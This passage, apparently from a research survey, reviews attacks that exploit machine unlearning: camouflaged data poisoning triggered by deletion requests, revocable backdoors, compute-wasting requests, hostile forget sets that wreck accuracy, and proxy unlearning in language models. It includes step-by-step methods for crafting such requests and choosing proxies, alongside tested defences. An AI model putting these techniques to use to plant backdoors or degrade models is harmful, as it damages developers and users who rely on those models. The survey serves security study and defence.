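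O'Brien and colleagues tried to reinforce their filter by training models on deliberately false biology, reasoning that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

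In Tice and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding text about well-behaved AI equal to 1% of the training data changed the model far more than deleting 9.3% of the data did. An attacker who could do either would therefore usually prefer planting text to getting text removed, unless a filter was likely to catch the planted text.

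## Planted data that does harm once other data is deleted

Someone who plants harmful training data risks discovery when the developer tests the finished model. Machine unlearning lets the attacker delay the harm. The attacker plants poison, which would make the model fail, and *camouflage data*, which cancels the poison's effect. The model behaves normally until the developer deletes the camouflage data at the attacker's request.

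*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced this attack. In its hypothetical example, a social network uses software to sort pictures into safe and unsafe. An attacker plants data meant to make the software pass one offensive picture of a politician, then triggers the effect shortly before an election by requesting the deletion of other data. Ordinary poisoning gives the attacker little control over the timing because it takes effect as soon as the developer deploys the model.

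### How camouflage works

The developer's training dataset has three parts:

D = D_clean ∪ P ∪ C

D_clean is everyone else's data, P is the poison, C is the camouflage, and ∪ means that the sets are combined. For a target input x with the correct label y, the attacker wants

f(x; D_clean ∪ P ∪ C) = y, but f(x; D_clean ∪ P) ≠ y

As before, f is the classifier's answer, which should be right while the camouflage is in the training data and wrong without it.

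A vote among the five nearest neighbours shows how this can happen. In the table, A4 means an example labelled A at distance 4 from the target. The target's correct label is A, the poison is B2 and B3, and the camouflage is A1.

| Training data | Five nearest neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A4, A5, B6, A7, B8 | A wins 3–2 |
| Clean, poison and camouflage | A1, B2, B3, A4, A5 | A wins 3–2 |
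| Clean and poison | B2, B3, A4, A5, B6 | B wins 3–2 |

Training examples push a neural network's parameters in different directions. The poison pushes the model towards the wrong label for the target, and the camouflage pushes it back. Di and colleagues made both by slightly changing the pixels of ordinary photographs and keeping the correct labels, so a person checking the images would probably see nothing wrong.

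### Results on image classifiers

In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the researchers altered 300 of the 50,000 training images (0.6%) as poison and another 300 as camouflage. They made five attempts on each of six types of neural network, and carried out the deletion by retraining from scratch. The whole attack counted as a success only if the model was right about the target before the deletion and wrong afterwards.

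| Network | Poison alone worked | Whole attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| ResNet-34 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The attack worked in 14 of 30 attempts. In 10 of the 16 failures, the poison was effective but the camouflage did not hide it, so the model was wrong about the target from the start.

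An attacker can rehearse on private copies of the model and use only planted data that worked there. Di and colleagues calculate that if each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts will succeed about 90% of the time (1 − 0.8^10). Rehearsing helps only if the results predict what will happen in the developer's model. In most of the experiments, the attacker knew the type of network and could calculate how training examples affected it. Some attacks also worked on a different type of network, but the researchers made only three attempts for each pair of network types.

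Larger photographs were harder to attack. On Imagenette and Imagewoof, two datasets with about 900 images per class, the researchers altered about 13% of the training data, and the whole attack worked in about 20% to 38% of attempts. Accuracy on other images shifted by up to 7%, which a developer might have noticed.

### Why exact unlearning and ownership checks fail

If the developer deletes the camouflage perfectly, the result is

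A(D \ C) = A(D_clean ∪ P)

As before, A is the training algorithm. The right-hand side is the model that honest retraining produces, which is also the model the attacker wants. The definition of unlearning requires only that the deleted data no longer affect the model, not that the remaining data be safe. A better unlearning method therefore can't fix the problem, and a worse one might leave some of the camouflage's protection in place.

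SISA, the exact method that splits the training data among several models, makes the attack require more planted examples. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) tested a similar attack on it. Without splitting, five poisoned examples and at most 15 camouflage examples were enough to attack one chosen input. With splitting, the number needed grew almost in proportion to the number of parts, so nine parts would require roughly nine times as many. The protection comes from the splitting, which presumably forces the attacker to influence several models, rather than from the exactness of the deletion. Splitting also lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs, especially for complex datasets.

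An ownership check doesn't stop the attack either, because the requester did supply the camouflage. A request to delete planted code would pass The Stack's GitHub account check, for example. A strict identity check could still help investigators find the attacker afterwards.

### Deletion requests for unaltered images

A reviewer who examined the images in a *Hidden Poison* request might notice the altered pixels. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025) introduces an attack called UNCLEAN, in which the deletion request contains only unaltered images.

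The attacker first adds a faint pattern, the trigger, to about 5% of the training images. Some of these images belong to the target class, which the attacker wants the model to choose, and the rest belong to another class. All keep their correct labels. Because the trigger appears in both classes, the model links it only weakly to the target class. The attacker then asks the developer to unlearn unaltered images from the other class, which breaks the trigger's link to that class and leaves its link to the target class.

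On four image datasets, the model put 27% to 28% of triggered images in the attacker's class before the deletion and 48% to 94% afterwards, depending on the dataset and unlearning method. One unlearning method also cut accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images from 79% to zero. Retraining without one person's cat pictures would not normally stop a model from recognising them as cats, so a developer who tested the forgotten images might become suspicious.

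Arazzi and colleagues tested five approximate unlearning methods but not retraining from scratch, which would probably weaken this attack. The triggered images from the other class would stay in the training data with their correct labels, so the model would still learn that the trigger does not always mean the attacker's class. UNCLEAN may therefore depend on side effects of approximate unlearning, whereas the attack in *Hidden Poison* works because the deletion is complete.

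An ownership check might also stop UNCLEAN. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* that its requests are not limited to images the attacker supplied. They built a version in which all the planted images keep their correct labels and the attacker asks to delete only camouflage images from its own contribution. The backdoor still became active after the deletion in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10, a set of ten classes from a larger photograph collection.

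Attackers may not need to see the developer's model either. In *ReVeil* (2025), the attacker prepares the poison and the camouflage offline and needs access only to their own data and the ordinary procedure for requesting deletion.

### Attacks on jointly trained models

In *federated learning*, several organisations train a model together without sharing their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. *Badfu* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one dishonest participant could plant a backdoor that a deletion request would activate. In its example, a hospital wants a shared diagnostic model to class its own marked X-rays as low-risk, to avoid scrutiny from insurers.

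The dishonest participant adds the same trigger to poison and camouflage images. The poison images carry the label the attacker wants, while the camouflage images keep their correct labels, so the model learns from them to ignore the trigger. In most tests there were five participants, and the planted images made up less than 1.7% of all the training data. The table gives the share of triggered images that the model put in the attacker's class.

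| Dataset and network | Before deletion | After full retraining | After approximate unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 24% | 97% | 90% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 20% | 92% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 22% | 99% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 11% | 91% | 49% |

In every case, full retraining helped the attacker more than approximate unlearning did, because it removed the camouflage more completely. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed within about three percentage points of the accuracy of a model trained without an attacker. A deletion request from an honest participant did not activate the backdoor, and in some tests it weakened the backdoor.

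The camouflage worked less well on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. With equal amounts of poison and camouflage, the backdoor worked on about 40% of triggered images before the deletion. Doubling the camouflage reduced this to 27%, and retraining without the camouflage raised it to 99%.

Lu and colleagues assumed that the dishonest participant held most of the images in the class it wanted the model to choose. That is plausible for a specialist hospital in a group of five. Someone who plants pages on the open web would usually have much less influence over a model.

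### Deleting the evidence

An attacker could also use deletion to hide an attack after the harm is done. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) designed a *revocable backdoor*, which works from the start and disappears once the developer deletes some of the planted images at the attacker's request. A later investigation of the model might find nothing.

The researchers altered 2,500 of the CIFAR-10 training images (5%), and the trigger worked 98% of the time. After 250 of these images were deleted, it worked 25% of the time with one approximate unlearning method and 4% with another. On ImageNet-10, deleting 100 images reduced the rate from 79% to 14% or zero.

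Deletion also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, from 94% to 90% with the first unlearning method and to 83% with the second. Deleting some of the planted images made ordinary backdoors much weaker too, so part of the effect comes from the unlearning methods rather than the attack's special design.

Exact unlearning would probably defeat this attack, because retraining from scratch would probably recreate the backdoor that the attacker wanted to remove. Of the 2,500 altered images, 2,250 would remain after the deletion, or 4.5% of the original training set. In another test, altering only 3% of the images was enough for the trigger to work 90% of the time. Keeping old versions of the model would also preserve the evidence, whichever unlearning method the developer used.

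### Deletion requests that waste computation

Planted data can also make deletion more expensive without making the model less accurate. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021), in *Hard to Forget*, attacked a method called certified removal, which guarantees that the unlearned model is statistically close to a retrained one. It works on fairly simple models, and makes a quick adjustment for each deletion while keeping a running limit on the accumulated error:

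β_new = β_old + e

β is the most that the error could have grown since the last full training, and e is the amount added by the latest deletion. When β passes a set threshold, the software retrains the model from scratch and resets β to zero. Retraining takes about a thousand times as long as a quick adjustment. The attacker plants examples that produce an unusually large e when the developer deletes them.

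The researchers measured how many deletions the software could handle quickly before it had to retrain.

| Data | Ordinary examples | Planted examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all ten digits | 71.6 | 18.5 | 74% |
| MNIST, only 3s and 8s | 132 | 8.15 | 94% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 119 | 38.9 | 67% |
| Motion-sensor readings | 42.2 | 8.95 | 79% |

Suppose a quick adjustment takes one unit of computation and retraining takes 1,000. For the 3s and 8s, 500 ordinary deletions would cause about four retrainings and use roughly 4,300 units. Deleting 500 planted examples would cause about 55 retrainings and use about 55,000 units, 13 times as much. Retraining after every request would take far more, 500,000 units, but with some other settings the planted examples did force a retraining every time.

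The attack worked almost as well when the attacker prepared the examples using similar data instead of the developer's own. The model's accuracy barely changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

Planted data can't slow down deletion methods that always take the same amount of time, but Marchant and colleagues warn that it might keep them from deleting data properly. The attack matters less for the largest language models, because a developer is unlikely to retrain one from scratch over a single request.

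### Scanning data before training

Scanning the training data could stop an attack before anyone sends a deletion request, but the existing tests are discouraging. In one successful attack, Di and colleagues found that the network's representations of planted and clean images overlapped, so a filter that looked for outliers would have missed the planted ones. They add that other researchers had since found defences against the poisoning technique behind the attack, and that these might also work against the camouflaged version.

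Many developers randomly flip and rotate training images to make a model more robust, which can also make the poison less effective. When Di and colleagues did both, the poison worked in 60% of attempts instead of 100%, although the camouflage became more reliable.

*Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) reports that when a developer had found only part of the poison, deleting that part and retraining from scratch repaired just 41% of the damage, because the model learned the trigger again from the rest. The paper's own method, which adjusts the trained model instead of retraining it, repaired 94%.

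In federated learning, the server can't scan the participants' data, but it can discard unusual changes to the model. Lu and colleagues tested two common ways of doing this. These defences made the backdoor harder to notice before the deletion, when it worked on only 1% to 7% of triggered images, but it worked on 77% to 96% afterwards.

### Checking what a deletion leaves behind

Lu and colleagues propose that the server compare the data in a deletion request with ordinary training data and reject suspicious requests. They did not test this check, and the unaltered images in an UNCLEAN request would presumably pass it. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026), a paper on unlearning in language models, also cautions that auditing only the data in the request may not be enough.

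*FedMUA* (2025) tested a defense in which the server treats a removal request as malicious if it would change the model more than about three quarters of the other requests would. The server then shrinks the change by multiplying it by a number such as 0.1 or 0.5. This reduced the harm from a different attack on federated unlearning. If the rule works as described, it would also weaken many honest requests, leaving data in the model that people had a right to remove.

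A developer could instead examine the data that would remain after the deletion. In the federated attack, the trigger appears with many labels before the deletion, but the planted images that remain all carry the attacker's label. A developer who could recognise the pattern would therefore see a warning sign that is absent from the request.

Another option is to delete everything a contributor supplied when they ask to delete part of it. This would remove both P and C, leaving only D_clean. However, an attacker could get around this by planting the poison from a second account, and an honest contributor might want to withdraw one photograph and leave the rest. No published work appears to have tested either of these checks on the remaining data against camouflaged poisoning.

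### Testing the model after a deletion

A standard accuracy test is unlikely to reveal an attack on one image, because the developer doesn't know which image to try. Finding a backdoor requires knowing the trigger or searching for it.

Neural Cleanse searches for small patterns that make a model assign images to a particular class. Lu and colleagues ran it before the deletion, when the backdoor was still dormant, and it found nothing. But it also missed an ordinary backdoor that was active from the start and wrongly flagged a class in a clean model, so it might not have done better after the deletion. Lu and colleagues recommend monitoring the model during training and after unlearning, but did not test this.

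In the UNCLEAN experiments, Neural Cleanse never identified the attacker's class. I-BAU was the best defence overall. It makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input, without first finding the trigger. With I-BAU, the model classified triggered images as the attacker's class 57% to 71% of the time after the deletion, compared with 88% to 93% without it.

A developer could also run the old and new models on the same large collection of images and investigate any image for which their outputs differ. This would catch an attack on a single image only if the collection included that image or a very similar one.

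### Handling requests in batches

Batching deletion requests is a good defense against attacks that waste computation. A developer who collects 500 requests can handle them all with one retraining, whatever data the attacker planted. The developer can't wait too long, though, because the GDPR requires companies to erase personal data "without undue delay".

Batching deletion requests would not prevent camouflaged poisoning, because the attack worked in Di and colleagues' experiments, which deleted all the camouflage at once. A fixed schedule would make it harder for an attacker to time the harm for an election, and would give the developer a regular occasion to test the new model thoroughly. These benefits are inferred from how the attacks work, and none of the experiments described here tested batching as a defence.

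### Large language models

As of early December 2026, no known published experiment has tested whether an outsider can plant data in a large language model's training corpus and then activate it with a deletion request. The attacks above targeted classifiers, almost all of them image classifiers. Lu and colleagues say they did not test text or generative models.

*Forgetting to Forget* (2025) comes closest, but there the attacker carries out the unlearning. The attacker takes an openly released language model, appears to remove some knowledge from it and publishes the result as compliant. When a prompt contains a hidden trigger, the model can use the knowledge again. Other researchers have attacked language models through unlearning requests without planting data first.

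Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments suggest that planting enough poisoned documents would be feasible, but nobody knows how many camouflage documents would be needed to hide the backdoor. Both the poison and the camouflage would also have to get past the developer's filters. If the developer then responded to the deletion request by blocking outputs, the camouflage would stay in the model's parameters, so the backdoor would stay hidden.

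An attacker might use a crawler opt-out instead of a deletion request. Suppose the attacker owns two websites, puts the poison on one and the camouflage on the other, and later blocks AI crawlers from the second. The opt-out would be valid because the attacker owns the site. A developer that applies opt-outs to old crawls, as the Apertus team does, would drop the camouflage from its next corpus and keep the poison. If the next model started from the previous one's parameters, as Apertus 1.5 did, some of the camouflage's effect might survive. This scenario is an inference from how the systems work.

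*From Anchors to Supervision* proposes a system in which the requester names a person or subject, and the developer's software decides what the model should unlearn. This could make the attack harder, because the requester doesn't choose the forget set and so can't simply ask for the camouflage to be deleted.

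## Unlearning requests that destroy a model's accuracy

A camouflage attack works only if the attacker planted data before training. *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needs no planted data. The attacker asks a service to unlearn images that were never in the model's training data, and unlearning them destroys the model's accuracy. On one dataset, requests to unlearn ten images made an accurate classifier do worse than random guessing.

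### Why a false request can do harm

The definition of unlearning assumes that the forget set is part of the training data, but the software will run on any images it receives.

A developer who retrains from scratch has nothing to fear from such a request. If the requested set R shares no images with the training data D, removing R leaves D as it was:

D \ R = D, so A(D \ R) = A(D)

Here A is the training algorithm. Gradient ascent offers no such protection, because it changes the parameters to raise the model's error on whatever images the request contains. This roughly undoes what the model learned from a real training image. If the model never learned from the image, there is nothing to undo, and the change can reduce its accuracy on other images.

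Huang and colleagues demonstrate this on a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each training image is a list of numbers x with a label y, which is +1 or −1. Training adds up all the images, each multiplied by its label:

h = y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + … + yₙxₙ

The model labels an image by multiplying it by h entry by entry, adding the products and taking the sign of the total. The software unlearns an image by subtracting its term yx from h. For a genuine training image, this gives exactly the same h as retraining without that image.

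The attacker takes m genuine images and shifts each one slightly, by an amount ε, in the direction that makes the software subtract a little of h itself as well:

h_new = h − (the m genuine terms) − (ε·m ÷ ‖h‖)·h

Suppose there are 100 training images, each of length 1 and almost unrelated to the others, so that the length of h, written ‖h‖, is about 10. If ε is 0.5, each request removes an extra 5% of h. Twenty requests cancel h, and thirty turn it into roughly −0.5h, so the model gives the wrong label for every image. With 10,000 training images, ‖h‖ is about 100 and slightly more than 200 requests would be enough. The attacker needs about 20% of the smaller dataset but only 2% of the larger one.

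Huang and colleagues warn that this calculation does not directly explain their neural network results, in which a handful of images damaged the model's accuracy. They suspect that a small change to an image's pixels can cause a much larger change in a neural network's gradient.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker in *Unlearn and Burn* is a data owner who holds some of the training images and knows which unlearning method the service uses. An attacker with full access also has the model's parameters, and can prepare the request on a private copy:

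1. Start with a few real training images.
2. Run the unlearning method on them.
3. Measure the new model's error on the rest of the data.
4. Calculate which small pixel changes would raise that error, and make them.
5. Repeat, typically hundreds or thousands of times, then submit the altered images.

The altered images look almost identical to the originals. A thousand rounds took about 70 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor for CIFAR-10, and 13 to 29 minutes for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

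An attacker who can only query the model has to find the harmful pixel changes by trial and error. The attacker adds random noise Δ to the images X, then subtracts it instead, and compares the results:

∇g(X) ≈ ((g(X + Δ) − g(X − Δ)) ÷ 2) · Δ

g(X) is the model's error on the remaining data after it has unlearned X. If adding the noise does more harm than subtracting it, the attacker moves the images in that direction.

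This attacker still needs a lot of access. Computing each value of g takes a complete unlearning run, and each round needs at least two values, so a thousand rounds take at least two thousand runs. For the attack to work on a real service, the service would have to let a stranger try thousands of deletions and measure the effect of each.

Preparing the images on a substitute model is more realistic. Huang and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 classifier and used it to design the request. Ten images lowered the real model's accuracy on its remaining training data by 48 percentage points on average, but a hundred images lowered it by less than 4 points.

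### How far accuracy fell

After honest requests of the same size, the CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 87% to 88% of test images correctly. The ImageNet classifier started at about 89%, judging by the size of the reported drop. In the worst cases, attacks with full access reduced accuracy to 3.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet. Attacks with queries only reduced it to 8.5% and 1.3%. Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%.

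The table gives the average fall in test accuracy, in percentage points, over five randomly chosen starting sets of each size.

| Images requested | CIFAR-10, full access | CIFAR-10, queries only | ImageNet, full access | ImageNet, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 36 | 35 | 62 |
| 20 | 82 | 25 | 69 | 54 |
| 50 | 81 | 14 | 86 | 50 |
| 100 | 81 | 10 | 88 | 24 |

The detailed results conflict with the 8.5% figure. The largest drop in accuracy from a query-only attack on CIFAR-10 is 38 points, which would leave accuracy at about 49%. Huang and colleagues also tried many settings for each attack and kept the most damaging. An attacker with a private copy of the model could do the same, but this would be much harder for one who had to test every setting on the live service.

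Gradient ascent was almost as vulnerable with a retain term, which is meant to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. With two common versions of this term, the worst attacks still cut accuracy on the remaining training data by at least 89 points. A request designed for one of the three methods could also succeed against another.

Any developer who tested the new model before releasing it would easily notice a fall in accuracy from 88% to 4%. The developer could restore the old parameters and lose only some computing time, although honest requests in the same batch would have to wait. The attack is therefore most dangerous to a service that unlearns automatically and deploys the result immediately. Huang and colleagues also made a less noticeable version that greatly reduced accuracy on one chosen class while lowering it by less than 10 points on the others.

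### Checking requests against the training data

The obvious defence is to check that the images in a removal request came from the training data. As with fingerprints in the proposed EU registry, the developer sets a threshold τ and accepts an image only if it differs from the nearest stored image by no more than τ. Setting τ to zero would stop the attack because only exact copies would pass, but honest people often don't have exact copies. Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards some detail, so someone who wants a portrait removed may have only a slightly different version of the training image.

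Suppose three honest copies differ from their originals by 0, 4 and 9 units, and a hostile image differs by 3. Then no threshold τ accepts every honest copy and rejects the hostile image. If the developer sets τ to 2, the check rejects the hostile image but also two honest copies, and if τ is 9, all four images pass.

Huang and colleagues tested six ways of measuring the distance. One compares pixels directly, which requires the developer to keep all the training images. Four use image hashes, which work much like the registry's fingerprints. The sixth, LPIPS, compares the images' representations inside a neural network. To simulate honest requests, they re-saved the original images as JPEGs at various quality levels.

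They summarised the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hostile image lies further from the originals than a randomly chosen honest copy does. AUROC is 1 for a perfect check and 0.5 for random guessing. They did not recommend a threshold or report detection and false-rejection rates at any threshold.

Most checks scored above 0.7 when the attacker could change the pixels freely, but scores often fell well below 0.5 when the attacker kept the changes small, which made the attack slightly less damaging. The hostile images were then usually closer to the originals than the honest copies were. LPIPS went from one of the best checks to the worst. A developer can't solve this by rejecting the closest images, since that would turn away people who have exact copies.

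A better defence is to use the request only to look up the nearest stored images, then unlearn those, so that the attacker's altered pixels never reach the unlearning software. This again requires the developer to keep the training data, and the attacker can still choose which real images to ask to have removed. Huang and colleagues used gradient ascent to unlearn each of 3,000 random sets of ten genuine CIFAR-10 images. The model's error on the remaining training data was 3.8% after unlearning a typical set and 30.9% after the worst one. Exact unlearning was also slightly sensitive to the choice of images, more so for larger sets.

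### Requests for data that was really used

In July 2025, Jasiorski and colleagues studied such requests and classified attackers by how many examples an attacker can have deleted, what share of the data the attacker can choose from, and what the attacker knows. An attacker may know nothing about the model, see only its answers, or see its parameters. Separately, an attacker may know nothing about the training data, know it, or have supplied some of it.

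In practice, hostile requests would arrive mixed with ordinary ones. Jasiorski and colleagues suggest that the ordinary requests could worsen the damage by removing more knowledge, or could stabilise the model and thwart the attack, but they did not test either possibility. An attacker who had calculated the effect of ten deletions would presumably find the result harder to predict if the service processed 500 others at the same time.

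Their experiments show that approximate unlearning can ruin a model's accuracy even without a clever attacker, when 5% of the training images are deleted at random. Fisher unlearning adds random noise to the parameters, in amounts that depend on how strongly each parameter affects the model's predictions. With this method, accuracy fell to the level of random guessing, 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 33% on AFHQ, a three-class set of animal faces. A method based on influence estimates left CIFAR-10 accuracy between 16% and 88%, depending on its settings. A developer who saw accuracy collapse after a batch of deletions might therefore blame poor settings and not suspect an attack.

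Their proposed protection, *healing*, replaces what the model lost. The developer keeps some images as spares, outside the original training. When someone requests an image's deletion, the developer unlearns it, finds the most similar spare (its "twin") and briefly trains the model on the twin together with the remaining data. In the main test, the researchers kept 30% of the data as spares and unlearned 25 images from a single class. The table shows accuracy before and after healing, using the best result for each method.

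| Dataset | Retrained without the 25 images | After Fisher unlearning | Healed | After influence unlearning | Healed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 84.4% | 99.0% | 90.2% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 66.8% | 91.4% | 80.3% | 91.2% |
| AFHQ | 99.4% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 91.7% | 99.7% |

Most of the recovery seems to come from the extra training rather than the twins. Training on the remaining data alone gave the best result in two of the six cases and came close in others. In a harder test on MNIST, the researchers used influence unlearning to remove the 25 images with the worst scores from the model, which cut accuracy to 11.7%. Five rounds of healing with twins raised it to 87.7%, but randomly chosen spares raised it to 92.7%.

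Healing may also defeat the purpose of an honest request. If the twin of a deleted portrait is another portrait of the same person, the model relearns much of what that person wanted removed. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe healing as suited to developers who want to meet a formal requirement without really removing the knowledge.

### Tests on language models

*Unlearn and Burn* covers only image classifiers and methods based on gradient ascent. Researchers have since found related weaknesses in language models, where even ordinary requests can do serious damage if repeated. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, calculates that if each request removes 3% of a model's remaining usefulness, 20 requests leave 0.97^20, or about 54%, of the original.

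*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how 300 successive unlearning requests affected Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. The requests concerned invented personal, copyrighted and harmful texts that the researchers had first trained the model on. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

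| Unlearning method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (model never trained on the deleted texts) | 66% | 59% |
| Gradient ascent | 24% | 0% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 62% | 47% |
| FIT, the researchers' method | 66% | 57% |

FIT skips passages that repeat earlier requests, uses gentler methods for texts that affect the model strongly, and changes only the quarter of the model's layers most relevant to each request. Xu and colleagues list a deliberate flood of requests as a threat and compare it to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with traffic. But they tested FIT on 300 ordinary requests, so the results don't show whether it would withstand requests designed to do harm.

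In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) designed unlearning requests that damage a model's accuracy. Unlearning a text often teaches a model to treat the words in it as a signal to make something up or claim ignorance, so the attacker fills the request with common, harmless words. If "recipe" were one of them, the model might start to fail when ordinary users asked for recipes. Ren and colleagues propose adding a term to the unlearning formula that confines the effect to the intended subject, and report that this makes models much more robust to the attack.

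*Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that, unlike the previous one, aims at particular answers. It targets reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, and tries to make them give a wrong answer with a convincing explanation. The researchers trained the models to judge whether film reviews were positive, then unlearned 1% to 5% of the training examples. Unlearning carefully chosen real examples did more harm than unlearning random ones. Adding a short string of hostile text to the examples did even more harm, and when 5% of the data was unlearned, it succeeded three times as often as adding random text.

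Chen and colleagues also attacked two ordinary language models using only real training examples. With one unlearning method, Mistral-7B lost nearly all its ability to reproduce the correct answers to the targeted questions, compared with about 38% after random deletions. Checking that each example came from the training data would not have stopped this. However, the deleted share is large. For a model trained on billions of documents, 1% would be tens of millions. The attack is more realistic against a developer who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand customer records.

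In *Refusal Is Not an Option*, Song, Kim and colleagues report that hostile unlearning requests can also weaken a language model's refusals of harmful instructions. Li and colleagues instead use requests about one subject to damage a model's knowledge of another.

### What commercial providers do

These attacks work only if a provider changes a model's parameters at an outsider's request. As of early December 2026, no known public evidence shows that any major language model provider does this. Huang and colleagues considered the immediate risk low in 2024 because few companies had deployed unlearning.

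OpenAI's removal procedure would be poorly suited to such an attack. The form asks for reasons, proof of identity, the personal details at issue, and links to ChatGPT conversations that contain them. It does not ask for training examples, so an attacker would have no obvious way to submit a carefully altered forget set.

In its overview of privacy safeguards, OpenAI offers to remove verifiable personal data "from model outputs". According to its consumer privacy page, it also removes personal identifiers from training data where possible and trains its models to decline questions about private individuals. OpenAI applies these general measures on its own initiative, not in response to individual requests.

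An earlier dispute suggests that OpenAI found even small corrections difficult. The Decoder reports that the company refused one person's request to correct data about them, saying it could not do so without affecting ChatGPT's ability to filter out all information about that person.

*Flexible, Efficient, and Stable Adversarial Attacks on Machine Unlearning* cites an offer by Stability AI as an example of unlearning. The company announced that artists could remove their work from the training data for version 3.0 of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. But if the company removed the pictures before training, no unlearning software ran, and a request to remove a picture that was never in the dataset would have had no effect.

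Smaller companies that run their own classifiers could be more vulnerable because they can apply published unlearning code to a model in minutes and may have nobody to review requests. No such company is known to have reported an attack of this kind.

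## Deleting one subject to damage another in a language model

A request can damage a language model without containing anything false or doctored. In November 2026 Li and colleagues described the *proxy unlearning attack*, in which someone asks a provider to make a model unlearn several subjects, the *proxies*, that the provider's rules allow people to remove. Unlearning them also removes much of the model's knowledge of another subject, the *target*, which is not mentioned in the request.

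The attack by Ren and colleagues needs a forget set filled with common words, which a reviewer might notice, while a proxy request needs only a list of names. The request does harm even though the requester is entitled to make it, the provider carries it out by a standard method, and a check afterwards confirms that the model has lost the proxies. Honest users could cause the same damage by accident.

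### Overlapping representations

A language model processes a name in successive stages called layers. Each layer turns the name into a long list of numbers, its *representation*, which works like an arrow with a length and a direction. Two subjects overlap if their arrows point in nearly the same direction. *Cosine similarity* measures this:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles.

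Suppose each representation had only two numbers, and the model computed a score for its knowledge of a subject by multiplying each number by its own weight and adding the products. The smallest change to the weights that lowers the proxy's score by 1 subtracts 0.16 from the first weight and 0.12 from the second.

| Subject | Representation | Similarity to proxy | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
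| Proxy | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Target | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Unrelated subject | (3, −4) | 0 | 0 |

The target loses almost as much as the proxy, and the unrelated subject loses nothing.

In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) proved a related result for linear regression. When one example is unlearned by gradient ascent, the extra error on a retained example grows roughly with the square of its overlap with the deleted one. They measured this error against a model retrained without the deleted example, so the error comes from the unlearning method and not from the loss of the data.

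Models have to store far more subjects than their representations have dimensions, so some subjects must overlap. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, illustrate this with a network of three neurons, which can keep three features at right angles but not six. They found overlaps in every layer of every language model they examined. In the first layer of one model, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" overlapped completely, although different companies make them. This may be partly because both names end in ".1".

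### Choosing the proxies

An attacker who can see the model's internal numbers chooses proxies as follows:

1. Put the target and every removable subject into the same set of questions, and record each name's average representation in every layer.
2. Adjust the representations by *whitening*, which shrinks the directions that dominate in all of them.
3. Calculate the similarity between the target and each removable subject, and keep those that reach 0.9 in at least one layer.
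4. Discard subjects that overlap with the target in very few layers, which may be coincidence, or in very many, because deleting those tends to damage the whole model.
5. Request the remaining subjects with the highest similarity.

Whitening is necessary because a model's raw representations all point in roughly the same direction. If every list in the example had 50 as a third entry, even the proxy and the unrelated subject would have a similarity of 0.99.

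The chosen proxies rarely resemble their targets. Across 10,078 pairs, Li and colleagues found an average spelling overlap of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an average similarity in meaning of 0.66. But the highest overlap between the representations of proxy and target averaged 0.99. A reviewer who looked only for synonyms or close relatives of protected subjects would miss many of these pairs.

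The 0.99 similarity overstates how alike two subjects are in ordinary use. In a sample of 30 pairs, the representations matched almost perfectly when the names appeared alone, but their similarity was only 0.26 when they appeared in questions. This was still about twice the similarity between targets and unrelated subjects.

### Damage to subjects nobody asked to remove

The main tests used two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The attacker could choose proxies from 100,000 subjects in Wikidata, a public database. The targets came from three datasets: CounterFact (general facts), UMLS (medical terms) and SBIC (terms for social groups, taken from annotated social media posts). The two unlearning methods were gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains the model to avoid its earlier answers about the requested subjects.

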